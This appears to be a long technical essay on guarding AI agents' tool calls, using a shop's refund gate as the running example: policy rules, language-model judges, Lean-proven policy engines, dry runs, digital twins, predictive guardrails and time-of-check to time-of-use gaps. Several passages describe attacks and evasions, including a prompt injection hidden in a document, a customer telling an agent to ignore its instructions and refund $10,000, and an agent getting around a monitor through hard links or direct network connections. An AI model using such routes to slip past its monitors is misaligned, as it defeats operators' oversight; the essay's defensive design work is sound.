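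The rules differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted a block as correct if the solution also avoided that call. They included a fifth rule, on basic-economy fares, that wasn't part of the main test:

| Rule | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked | Precision | Change in success without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
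| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage rule was deterministic but usually wrong, and it blocked 40 changes that the agent should have made. A team can catch a faulty rule like this by running it on past requests and checking what it would have blocked.

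Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation rule accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The last column supports this only weakly. If one rule produced a gain of about 12 points, removing it should lower success by far more than the 2 points observed. Removing the passenger rule apparently raised success, although all its blocks were correct. Success also changed by 5 points on tasks where no rule took effect, so differences of this size may be noise. The precision figures are more reliable, but they don't show how many forbidden changes a rule missed. And since an agent may propose the same forbidden cancellation several times, the 161 blocks can't be treated as independent tests.

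In one task, the customer gives false information about a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts across several configurations with the rules, and at most once in 16 without them. The cancellation rule worked because it read the facts of the booking from the database. More forceful instructions wouldn't have helped, because the agent had those facts wrong.

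Policy rules help only when the tools would otherwise allow forbidden changes. In the benchmark's retail part, the tools already refuse many such changes, and successes on eight tasks fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 with the rules on. Most of that drop came from a bug in a rule that blocked corrected requests. On another benchmark, where bad calls usually return errors, a rule that checked whether the requested tool existed never blocked anything in 200 cases. A shop whose refund tool already rejects amounts above the balance gains little from repeating that rule in the gate, as long as the tool reads current records and every refund goes through it.

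The choice of tasks matters just as much. The gain was 30.0 points, instead of 12.4, on eight tasks picked because they invited this kind of error. Reddy and colleagues also used the same 50 tasks to write the rules and to test them. The second run makes it unlikely that the gain came from a lucky sample, but it can't show how the rules would do on new tasks. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of telling the agent why.

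A newer model gained too. With gpt-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This run had only five attempts per task and no repetition, and its confidence interval starts at 0.4 points. Palumbo and colleagues provide something close to a replication. They wrote their own rules for the same 50 tasks and used a different model as the customer:

| Agent | Airline success without rules | With rules |
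|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% |

In retail, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%, again consistent with tools that enforce their own rules.

By late 2026, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2 are both old, and the size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to current models. Rules can't help much when an agent rarely proposes a forbidden change. Gemini, which did best of the three agents when run without rules, didn't improve at all with them. The finding about tools still applies, because if a tool accepts forbidden cancellations, a correct rule in front of it blocks them whichever model proposes them.

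The precision of the rules matters more as models improve, because mistaken blocks make up a larger share of all blocks. Suppose a rule catches every forbidden change but also blocks 1% of valid ones. If a weak agent proposes 1,000 changes and 100 are forbidden, the rule blocks those 100 and 9 valid ones, so 92% of its blocks are correct. If a strong agent proposes 1,000 changes and only one is forbidden, the rule blocks that one and about 10 valid ones, so only 9% of its blocks are correct. The rule may still be worth having if the forbidden change would be harmful enough, but staff who see ten mistaken blocks for each correct one will be tempted to switch it off.

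### A language model as judge

A company can write its rules in English instead of Rego and have a second language model apply them. Google offers this as *semantic governance policies*, which were still in preview when Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* described them. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a gateway intercepts each response from the agent's model and passes any proposed tool call to the second model, along with the user's request, the conversation, the list of tools and the company's rules. The second model checks whether the call matches the user's request and follows the rules. If the call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a denial message.

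One sample rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, so the judge should deny a refund of $89. The judge can only allow or deny, so holding such a refund for a person to review requires another mechanism. In the sample setup from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the gateway fails closed if it can't reach the judge. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, so agents have to call their models without streaming.

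The main advantage of a judge is that it can consider intent. If a user asks for a summary of her calendar and the agent proposes to send an email, the judge can detect the mismatch without a rule about email. Help Net Security relays an example in which an agent reads a planning document with hidden text telling it to delete a folder of drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. In the shop, a customer might ask to exchange a jacket, and the agent might propose a $140 refund. The Rego policy would allow the refund because the amount is within the balance, but a judge that reads the conversation could deny it.

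But a judge may give different verdicts on the same case. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns that the verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. She recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them and using the policies alongside other controls.

Another limitation matters more for refunds. The judge Sehrawat describes decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, and she advises developers to put any facts that a policy depends on into the agent's instructions. That works for the date of an earnings release, but a refund balance changes with every payment. If the agent read the order before a colleague refunded $100, the conversation contains the old balance, and the judge will allow a $180 refund even if its arithmetic is correct. The conversation also includes any false claim the customer makes, which could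 mislead the judge as it misled the airline agent.

Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a Google demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. Deterministic checks outside the model enforce a fixed transaction limit.

Sistla and colleagues compared the two approaches on recorded runs of coding agents. Their monitor applied formal rules to what each command actually did. The judge was Claude Code's Auto Mode, which reviews commands before they run, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. They tested the judge with its standard instructions and again with their formal policy added.

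| Monitor | Attacks stopped (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Judge, standard instructions | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Judge with the formal policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

When given the policy, the judge blocked fewer harmless runs than the formal rules did, but it missed more attacks than it had without the policy. It sometimes allowed connections to addresses that weren't on the policy's list, which a program would have caught with a simple comparison. It also missed attacks hidden inside scripts, since it saw only the command that started them. Its verdict on the same run could change from one test to the next.

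The comparison favours the formal rules in two ways. It includes only runs whose actions the monitor could trace and its policy language could describe, so the 100% doesn't apply to other attacks. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy on recorded runs from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too many harmless runs. They estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can't be judged without understanding their content. For example, rules about files can't catch an agent that plants a flaw in a file it is allowed to edit, so a judge that catches some of these attacks is better in such cases.

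This suggests that the refund gate should use rules to check amounts, balances, roles and quotas, because the database stores these values and a program can compare them without error. A judge can add an objection when a call doesn't fit the customer's request, but it shouldn't be able to override a rejection by the rules, since a customer could then get the money by persuading the judge.

### What machine-checked policy engines prove

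A policy engine can have bugs, so some developers prove properties of their engines in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a mathematical proof.

A refund rule is a simple example of such a proof. Let *P* be the price of the order and *R*ₙ the total refunded after *n* refunds. The policy allows the next refund *a* only if *R*ₙ + *a* ≤ *P*, so the new total, *R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ + *a*, is also at most *P*. Since the total starts at zero, it can never exceed the price, whatever sequence of refunds the agent proposes, including sequences that testing would not cover.

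The proof also assumes that every refund passes through the gate, that the price doesn't fall after a refund, and that the shop records each refund before checking the next one. If the last assumption fails and two requests for $140 arrive together, the gate may check both against the $100 already refunded and approve them, so the customer ends up with $380.

Sistla and colleagues prove four general properties of their engine. Adding permissive rules can't undo a denial, no rule can bypass a required policy, rule order doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves the monitor's security labels unchanged. They also prove seven statements about the 24-rule policy in their benchmark. One is that an agent that starts with no data labelled secret never receives any, however many steps it takes. A language model writes these proofs, which is safe because the Lean proof checker rejects any incorrect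 proof.

All of this concerns abstract actions such as "copy this file" or "upload that one". Separate software determines which of these a real command performs by running the command in isolation and tracing its requests to the operating system. Sistla and colleagues have no proof that this software is correct, so they tested it with random sequences of file operations and with an agent instructed to get around the monitor. The agent's attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version because of flaws in the tracing, such as overlooking *hard links*, which give one file two names. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded, though the test had only ten tasks.

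*Agenra* similarly limits its proofs to its core, which runs the same Lean functions that the proofs describe, so nobody has to translate the verified design into another language by hand. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies, passes each call to the core and invokes the tools, and they assume that calls arrive one at a time. Palumbo and colleagues state comparable conditions for their monitor, though they don't offer a machine-checked proof. The monitor must intercept every relevant action, and the facts it receives must be true. An agent can escape it by running code that opens a network connection directly instead of through a monitored library.

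An engine proven to enforce policies correctly can still allow harmful actions if the policy lacks a necessary rule. In *Agenra*'s report example, the engine correctly enforced every version of the policy, but the first two versions had gaps. The first required only that the email to Alice contain public data, so an agent could use up the single permitted email on unrelated public text, and the real report would never arrive. The second also required the text to come from the tool that removes confidential fields, but an agent could run an attacker's text through that tool and send the result. A third rule, requiring the tool's input to be the report itself, prevented this.

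Many companies keep their rules in a handbook, which a language model can translate into a formal policy. The model may omit or invent conditions, so Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement in the handbook has a matching formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the handbook. This check would detect that the translation had omitted a limit on total refunds, but it would not detect that the handbook itself lacked one.

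## Simulating the action before it runs

The $180 refund passes the schema check and the first version of the refund policy, which checked only the size of each request. The simulation check then computes the shop's records as they would be after the refund. Those records would show $280 in refunds on a $240 order, so the check rejects the action.

### From snapshot to verdict

The gate first reads the order and its payments at a single moment, so that the figures belong together. It then applies the canonical form to a copy of those records, preferably with the same code that the live refund tool uses, and compares the copy with the original:

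```
simulation(action):
    before = snapshot(records the action may touch)
    after  = run(action, copy of before, no live credentials)
    if after is missing:                        return REJECT
    diff   = compare(before, after)
    for invariant in invariants:
        if invariant(before, after, diff) is not TRUE:
            return REJECT, with the reason
    return ALLOW
```

As with the other checks, the gate also rejects the action if the simulation returns an error or times out. The gate passes the snapshot's state version to the final step, which must handle any changes made after the simulation.

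| | Before | After $180 | After $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the order | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| Total refunded | $100 | $280 | $220 |
| Payments to the customer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Other orders changed | – | 0 | 0 |

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold whatever the action does. The shop could require that total refunds never exceed the price, that a refund creates exactly one payment of the stated amount, and that no other order changes. The last condition is the broadest because it rejects changes that nobody thought to forbid individually.

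The $180 refund breaks the first invariant. The gate returns the reason to the agent, and the agent proposes $120 instead. This new proposal starts again from the schema check. The simulated total is now $220, and the refund passes.

The improved policy, which adds earlier refunds to the new one, would also have caught the $180 refund. Simulation is more useful when a tool does something not specified in its arguments. Suppose the refund tool also automatically returned a $10 delivery charge. A $140 refund would pass the improved policy, since $100 + $140 = $240, but the simulated total would be $250.

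A database command often doesn't show how many rows it will affect. An agent asked to remove test accounts might propose deleting every customer whose name begins with "Test". A simulation would list any real customers named Testa or Tester among the matches, and an invariant could block such a deletion if it covered more than 20 rows.

Someone who forgets a limit in the policy can also forget it in the invariants, though an invariant on total refunds at least covers every tool that returns money.

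### Four kinds of simulation

| Kind | Fidelity | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target system's own dry run | High for the steps it includes | Usually seconds, sometimes minutes | Omits later steps, or triggers a hook that acts for real |
| A transaction that is rolled back | Very high within one database | Milliseconds, plus locks that delay other users | Effects outside the database remain |
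| A physical model or digital twin | Depends on the model and the measurements | Seconds to minutes, plus building and maintaining the model | The model differs from the equipment |
| A language model's prediction | Uncertain | Extra model calls for each action | A plausible but wrong prediction |

### Dry runs in Terraform and Kubernetes

Terraform, a HashiCorp program, manages cloud infrastructure. A team describes the servers, networks and databases it wants, and Terraform makes the necessary changes. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the `plan` command reads the current state of existing objects, compares it with the description and lists the changes that would make them match, without carrying them out. If an agent edits the description, a gate can read the plan in machine-readable form and reject it if it would delete a database.

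The team can save the Terraform plan to a file. HashiCorp explains that when Terraform applies a saved plan, it makes only the changes listed there, so the gate can check exactly what will run. The file needs protection because it stores any passwords in the plan as readable text. An unsaved plan is only a prediction, and other people's changes can make it wrong before anyone applies it.

Some of the command's options can mislead a gate. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform skips reading the real objects, which saves time but can make the plan incomplete or incorrect. With `-detailed-exitcode`, it returns 0 for no changes, 1 for an error and 2 for a valid plan with changes. A fail-closed gate accepts only 0 and 2, because a process killed by the operating system returns some other number, which a gate that rejects only 1 would treat as success.

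A plan can also contain gaps. According to phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command*, values that the cloud provider assigns later, such as a server's network address, appear as "(known after apply)". If an invariant requires an internal address, an unknown address doesn't satisfy it, so the gate has to reject the plan. The team can solve this by setting a fixed address in the description. The provider may still refuse a change that looked fine in the plan, for example because the account has reached its quota.

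Kubernetes runs more of the real process during a dry run. The feature's design document, *KEP-576* (2018), specifies that everything except storage runs as normal. The server merges the change into the existing object, runs the admission checks and returns the object it would have saved. Trying to create an object that already exists produces the usual error. The server leaves randomly generated names and identifiers empty, since the real run would generate different ones.

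Knative is an add-on for running web services. Its documentation page *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends a server-side dry run for previewing default values because the dry run also runs Knative's own webhooks. To see only what would change, developers can use `kubectl diff`, which Kubernetes (2019) introduced alongside the dry run.

The gate has to use `--dry-run=server`, which runs the process described above. The `--dry-run=client` setting only prints the object that would be sent, without any server checks. Even a server dry run stops before storing the object. In a real run, other parts of Kubernetes then read the stored object and start the programs it describes, and the dry run doesn't predict whether those programs will work.

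### Rolling back a transaction

Databases group changes into *transactions*. The changes take effect together when a program commits the transaction, and disappear if the program rolls it back. The gate can therefore make the change, look at the result and cancel it:

```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount) VALUES ('5b21', 180.00);
SELECT sum(amount) FROM refunds WHERE order_id = '5b21';   -- 280.00
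ROLLBACK;
```

This is the most faithful simulation of the four, because the database applies its real rules to the real data. Under the usual settings, other users never see the $280. But the database may lock the affected rows until the rollback, so simulating a large change can delay customers.

Even within the database, a simulation that ends in a rollback can miss errors and leave traces. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can postpone checking some rules until a transaction commits, so a simulation that never commits would skip them unless the gate forces an immediate check. PostgreSQL also doesn't reuse automatically assigned numbers after a rollback, so simulated refunds may leave gaps in the shop's refund numbers.

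The rollback can't recall a payment or an email, so the simulated transaction should include only the shop's own records, with a stand-in for the payment service.

### A digital twin of a chemical plant

Engineers can't try out a new temperature in a distillation column and then roll it back, but they can first test it on a *digital twin*, a computer model that starts from the equipment's current state and calculates what would happen next. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that a rule can confirm that a requested temperature is within the permitted range, but it takes a simulation to find that the plant can't reach it because the cooling is already at full power.

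In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared several ways of checking agents' actions on a simulated acetone plant at Imperial College London. When equipment failed, a language model could change the targets of the plant's controllers, adjust the feed or start a standby pump. It couldn't override the safety interlocks, which shut the plant down if, for example, the pressure rose too high. They ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18.

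They tested five configurations with four models. The first ran any well-formed plan. In the second, the language model judged its own proposal in a separate call. The third used a digital twin. The fourth applied deterministic rules on evidence, authority and operating procedures, and the fifth added a 30-minute simulation to those rules.

The digital twin copied the plant's state and simulated the next 30 minutes twice, once with the proposed plan and once with no action. A plan passed if the simulated plant returned to acceptable conditions for at least two minutes without crossing a safety limit or triggering a new serious alarm. The model could make up to four proposals. If none passed, the system ran the best one, provided it did better than no action.

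The comparison with doing nothing is necessary because a plant with a fault can't wait. The system could even run a plan that it expected to end in a shutdown, as long as the plan delayed the shutdown. A refund can wait, so a refund gate shouldn't copy this rule.

The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped:

| Validation | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
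|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Model as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Deterministic rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

In the first column of results, the model could intervene every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other columns, it made one decision per fault and another only if a serious new alarm or pump failure occurred. The two setups also diagnosed faults differently.

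With one decision per fault, the agents based on GPT-5 nano, Qwen and Mistral had 5 to 8 stops with validation, compared with 18 without an agent. Most of this improvement came from having an agent at all, since each model had 7 stops without validation and still had 7 with the digital twin.

When GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly, the twin helped more, and it reduced stops from 9 to 5. In one of these scenarios, a drum that collects liquid from the column began to leak at minute 10. The unvalidated agent lowered the target level for the drum, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about minute 23, compared with minute 46 without an agent. With the twin, the system reduced the feed and raised a temperature target, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. The harmful command was valid in form, and its effect became clear only from the flows in and out of the drum.

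Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, improved most with deterministic rules, from 13 stops to 7. Blocking bad actions can't explain all of this improvement, because the unvalidated agent did nothing in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. With the rules, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The rules require a structured record of evidence and procedures, and filling it in may have prompted the model to act. With the model judge, stops increased from 13 to 15.

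Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance.

The twin's main drawback was delay. GPT-5 nano took about 8 seconds per decision without validation, 28 with deterministic rules and 118 with the twin. Simulations took up 117 of the 147 minutes that the twin configuration spent on decisions. The twin used 2.8 million tokens across the 20 scenarios, compared with 0.9 million without validation and 4.8 million with the rules. The model calls for all 100 of these GPT-5 nano runs cost $1.58.

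These delays did no harm in the experiment because it paused the plant while the agent and validator worked, but they could in a running plant. If the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails, the simulated plant stops about 414 seconds later unless someone intervenes. With Mistral 7B on the researchers' own hardware, a decision with the twin took 405 seconds on average. That would leave about 9 seconds to detect the fault and for the standby pump to take effect.

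The twin was also an exact copy of the simulated plant, which no twin of a real plant can be. It used the same equations and started from the true state, including faults that the agent might have misdiagnosed. In the leak scenario, it already contained the leak at its correct size. A real plant's twin would have to estimate the leak from imperfect measurements, and if it modeled the drum as intact, it could approve the command that drained the drum faster. The results therefore probably overstate how well simulation would work in a real plant.

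Even with this perfect twin, seven stops remained in most configurations. Four of the scenarios involved a loss of condenser cooling, and a separate analysis found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits. A validator can approve a good plan only if one exists and the agent proposes it.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues recommend allowing only a few retries when each one needs a simulation. They also recommend telling the agent which limit its plan would break, by how much, and which equipment is involved. If the agent runs out of attempts, a fallback designed in advance takes over.

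### Language models as predictors

Often no dry run or physical model is available, for instance when an agent clicks a button on someone else's website. In such cases, some researchers use a language model to predict what will happen.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's system-wide version of Python so that one project will run. The upgrade fixes the immediate problem but breaks other software that depends on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system. SafePred uses a model to predict the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term consequences. If the predicted outcome violates a written policy, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action.

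Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. On one of them, agents completed tasks up to 21.4% better than they did with guardrails that considered only the current step. These results don't establish that accurate predictions caused the improvement.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictive guardrails with four models on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. When a gate enforced the predictions on digital tasks, safety scores rose by 2.7 to 10.1 points across all four models, but task completion fell by 8.4 points for one model and 4.7 for another. On household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for one model and fell for the other three. Enforcing predictions used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without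 them on digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

Letting the agent choose whether to request a prediction worked less well. On digital tasks, agents requested one in only 25% to 47% of runs, and safety scores fell for two of the four models.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions. With Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks, the average scores out of 100 were:

| Information given to the gate | Safety | Task completion |
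|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant content | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted predictions produced the highest safety score, but the agent completed almost nothing, so it had few chances to break a rule. A gate's safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

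Actually running each action in an isolated sandbox did no better than asking a model to predict the result, because agents still broke rules later in the task. Other kinds of simulation could have the same problem. A refund gate is less exposed to it because each snapshot includes earlier refunds, so the invariant on the total also catches an excess that builds up over several actions.

A predictor's accuracy can also be misleading. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time but detects none of the risky ones. Zhao and colleagues found models with fairly high accuracy that missed many risky actions, especially when predicting several steps ahead.

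When a dry run can't compute a result, it usually returns an error, and the gate rejects the action. But a language model asked to predict the result will usually produce a confident description even when it lacks the necessary information. The gate should therefore treat the prediction like a model judge's verdict, as an extra reason to reject or hold an action.

### When the real result differs

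Cryptocurrency wallets are a documented case in which simulated and real results differ. Some wallets execute a transaction locally before the user signs it, using the current state of the blockchain, the shared ledger that records balances. *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (2025) recommends this as protection against hacked websites. If a site has secretly changed the recipient's address, the simulation shows that the money would go to someone else.

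*WalletProbe* (2025) found that local simulations of real transactions could differ from the recorded results. A blockchain executes transactions in groups called blocks, and an earlier transaction in the same block can change a price or balance that the user's transaction depends on. An attacker can arrange this. All ten wallet extensions that offered simulation had this weakness because each simulated the user's transaction alone.

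A simulation can also go wrong because the copy runs different code. If the shop updates its refund tool to return delivery charges but not the simulator, the simulator will predict totals that are too low. The gate should log each predicted change and compare it with the actual one. This comparison comes too late to stop a mispredicted refund, but after a mismatch the shop can hold later refunds until someone finds the cause. Vyas, Gill and colleagues recommend similar monitoring for slow changes in a plant, where operators may still have time to intervene.

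A simulation can be unrealistic if it runs with the wrong permissions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines online organizations whose members vote on proposals containing executable code, and checks whether the code matches its description. Running a proposal's code directly often fails because it may require special privileges or a successful vote. The system therefore simulates the whole process, including the vote, without using an administrator's account. An agent's gate should likewise run the simulation with the permissions the action would really have, because an administrator's account could hide a permission error or give the action access to more data.

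Other effects happen in systems that the copy doesn't include. The shop can predict its own refund record, but not whether the customer's bank will accept the payment or whether a partner's loyalty program will deduct points. A stand-in payment service that always returns "success" doesn't help. The gate should allow the refund only if its invariants don't depend on such effects, and otherwise hold it for a person or reject it.

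### Simulations that cause side effects

Running a tool on a copy of the database leaves the real database unchanged, but it can still have other side effects. If the refund tool also emails the customer, the simulation could send a real message announcing a $180 refund that the gate then rejects. The tool might also notify the warehouse or call an outside service that charges for each request.

A dry run can itself have side effects. Some of Kubernetes' built-in admission checks change data while they run, such as the one that deducts each request from a quota. A real request can fail after that deduction, so Kubernetes already had a process for correcting the quota. But many dry runs could overwhelm that process, so the dry-run feature's designers planned to tell each check when a request was only a dry run, and to change the checks that had side effects.

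Webhooks are harder to control because other people write them. Kubernetes therefore rejects any dry run that would call a webhook that hasn't declared support for dry runs. Webhook developers may have to remove side effects from their code before they can declare support. Kubernetes can't verify the declaration, so a dry run can still cause real side effects if a careless developer wrongly declares support.

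An agent's gate can enforce the restriction itself by running the simulation without live credentials or access to the outside network. Stand-ins replace the email, warehouse and payment services and record every call. The gate adds these calls to the difference, so an invariant can limit a refund to one payment and one email. If the tool calls a service without a stand-in, the simulation fails and the gate rejects the action.

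Isolation also matters when the action runs code from an unknown source. Such code may detect the simulation and behave harmlessly until the real run, so a clean result doesn't prove the code is safe.

### Executing first and undoing later

An alternative is to run the action, examine the result and undo the action if something is wrong. This avoids errors in the simulation because the result is real. It is also quicker when most actions are good, since only the bad ones need extra work. Programmers do this with *version control*, which stores earlier versions of files and can restore them. If an agent edits a file badly on its own branch, someone can discard the edit before anyone else uses it.

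An action can be undone only if the earlier state can be fully restored, someone notices the problem in time and nobody has acted on the result. Deleted files can be fully restored only if there is a current backup. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent deletes log files to tidy up, and auditors later can't trace what happened. If the agent deleted the record of its own action, perhaps nobody would know there was anything to undo.

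An email fails these tests as soon as someone reads it. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, it can apologize in a second message, but the stranger will still know the address.

Payments are harder to reverse than they look. If a shop refunds a customer $180 instead of $140, it can ask her to return the extra $40, but she may have spent it or may refuse. Charging her card again needs her permission, and the card may have expired. Even if she pays, the shop has used staff time and she has had to help correct its mistake. Accountants call the second payment a correction because both payments remain in the records.

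Some services offer a short delay instead. An email program can keep a message in the outbox for 30 seconds and let the sender cancel it, and a payment service may accept a refund but not send the money until the evening. The shop can use that time for slower checks. But it can cancel only while the message is still in the outbox or the money is still with the payment service. The checks therefore have to finish before the delay ends, and if any check is unfinished by then, the shop has to cancel the action.

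## The final step that rechecks, commits and executes once

The $120 refund has passed all four checks and would bring the total refunded on the $240 order to $220. Before the payment goes out, another worker refunds the customer $50 for late delivery. If the gate now pays the $120, she will have received $270.

Each verdict was correct for the records the check read. The fault lies in the gap between checking and acting, known as a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the classic form, in which an attacker swaps a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it. Rerunning the checks just before the payment shortens the gap, but another refund can still arrive between the last check and the payment.

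### Comparing state versions

The remedy is to compare the version and change the order in a single database operation. Suppose every order has a version number that rises by one whenever anything in the order changes. The checks read order 7731 at version 17, and the $50 refund then raises it to 18. The final step sends the database an update that records the $120 refund only if the order is still at version 17. No order matches, so the database changes nothing and the final step rejects the refund. If the agent proposes it again, the policy check rejects it because $150 has already been refunded and only $90 remains.

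Systems offer this comparison in several forms. In a *compare-and-swap*, a data store replaces a value only if the current value matches the one the caller expects. In a *conditional request*, a program sends a web service the version it last saw, in a header called `If-Match`, and the service refuses the change if the version has moved on. A database transaction can compare and change several records together:

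```
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders
   SET pending = pending + 120.00, version = version + 1
 WHERE id = '5b21' AND version = 17;
-- no row changed: ROLLBACK and reject
INSERT INTO refund_attempts (key, amount, status)
VALUES ('ticket-5512-refund-1', 120.00, 'pending');
COMMIT;
```

This transaction reserves the $120 rather than paying it, because the payment service is a separate system that the database can't include. The policy and simulation checks count pending refunds as already paid, so another worker who tries to refund $50 after the commit finds only $20 available. The version number also prevents the two simultaneous $140 refunds that could defeat the proof about the refund rule, because both requests require version 17 and only the first can match it.

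The comparison has to cover everything the checks relied on. If the shop keeps disputes in another table, a new dispute doesn't change the order's version, so the transaction must compare the dispute record too and lock both records until it commits. A version number that covers too much causes needless rejections. If it covered the whole customer account, a change of address would block a refund.

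The final step could instead test the rule itself, by replacing the version test in the `WHERE` line with `refunded + pending + 120 <= price`. If the other worker had refunded $20, this condition would allow the $120 refund, for a total of exactly $240, while the version test would make the agent start over. But the condition protects only against changes to those three values. Repeating a few checks adds little delay for an agent that takes seconds to propose an action, so the version test is the better default.

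### Targets that can't compare

Many websites and older systems accept a change without any condition. The gate can then only check as late as possible. If other people change a record at an average rate *r*, and the gap between the last check and the action lasts *w*, the chance of a change in the gap is roughly *r* × *w*. For an order that changes once an hour, a 10-second gap gives

10 / 3,600 ≈ 0.28%.

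For a gap of 0.13 seconds, the chance is about 0.004%. This estimate assumes that the changes are unrelated to the agent's action. A customer who writes to two support agents at once makes overlapping refunds much more likely, and an attacker may deliberately time a change to fall within the gap.

Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025), which shares its short title with the study of voting proposals, examines this problem in agents. They took 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read and that could change in between. They tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

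- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two risky calls into one tool, so that the model didn't have to think between them, cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

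With all three together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank by 95%. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable tasks fell from about eight to five, which could be chance, so the shorter gap is the firmer result. The two calls in the fused tools are still 0.07 seconds apart, and nothing stops another program from changing the data during that time, although Lilienthal and Hong call the tools atomic.

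Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites that changed after the agent had looked at them. In one case, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is deciding. In another, a subscription window appears over the link the agent is about to click. All ten agents acted on the old value whenever a price or stock level changed, and they let every time-limited code expire. Three resisted the layout changes because they located buttons by their identity in the page rather than their position on the screen. Resolving "order 7731" to a fixed identifier protects the refund in the same way, but it doesn't protect against a changed balance.

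Their defence records every relevant change to the page while the model plans, and cancels the action if a check just before execution finds one. They added it to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The share of cases in which the agent acted on outdated information fell from 100% to 0%. These percentages don't include needless cancellations, which Jiang and colleagues expect on sites that keep refreshing their advertisements. A warning in the agent's instructions made no difference. The defence still leaves about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. To close that gap, they propose that browsers accept an action together with a precondition and carry it out only if the precondition still holds, as web services can with `If-Match`.

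If the target system can't check that the data is unchanged before applying an action, but every change goes through the gate, the final step can lock the order and process one refund at a time. If others can change the data without going through the gate, some risk remains, and the operator has to decide whether the action is worth it. Holding the action for a person to review doesn't help with this, because a person takes longer to answer than a program, which gives the data more time to change.

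Few researchers have studied the gap in agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by main subject and found two about it. Other papers mention it in passing, as Commey's does for files. Rashidi also cites a real flaw of this kind in Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a project before it runs the project's code. Versions before 1.0.111 could run some of that code before the user answered. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

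### Binding the decision to the action

A state version protects the records from changing unnoticed, and the gate needs similar protection for the action and the decision. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, uses a *manifest*, a record that ties one decision to one exact action in one exact situation. For the $120 refund, it would contain at least the following:

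| Field | Content | Change it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Action digest | Fingerprint of the canonical form | Another amount or payment card |
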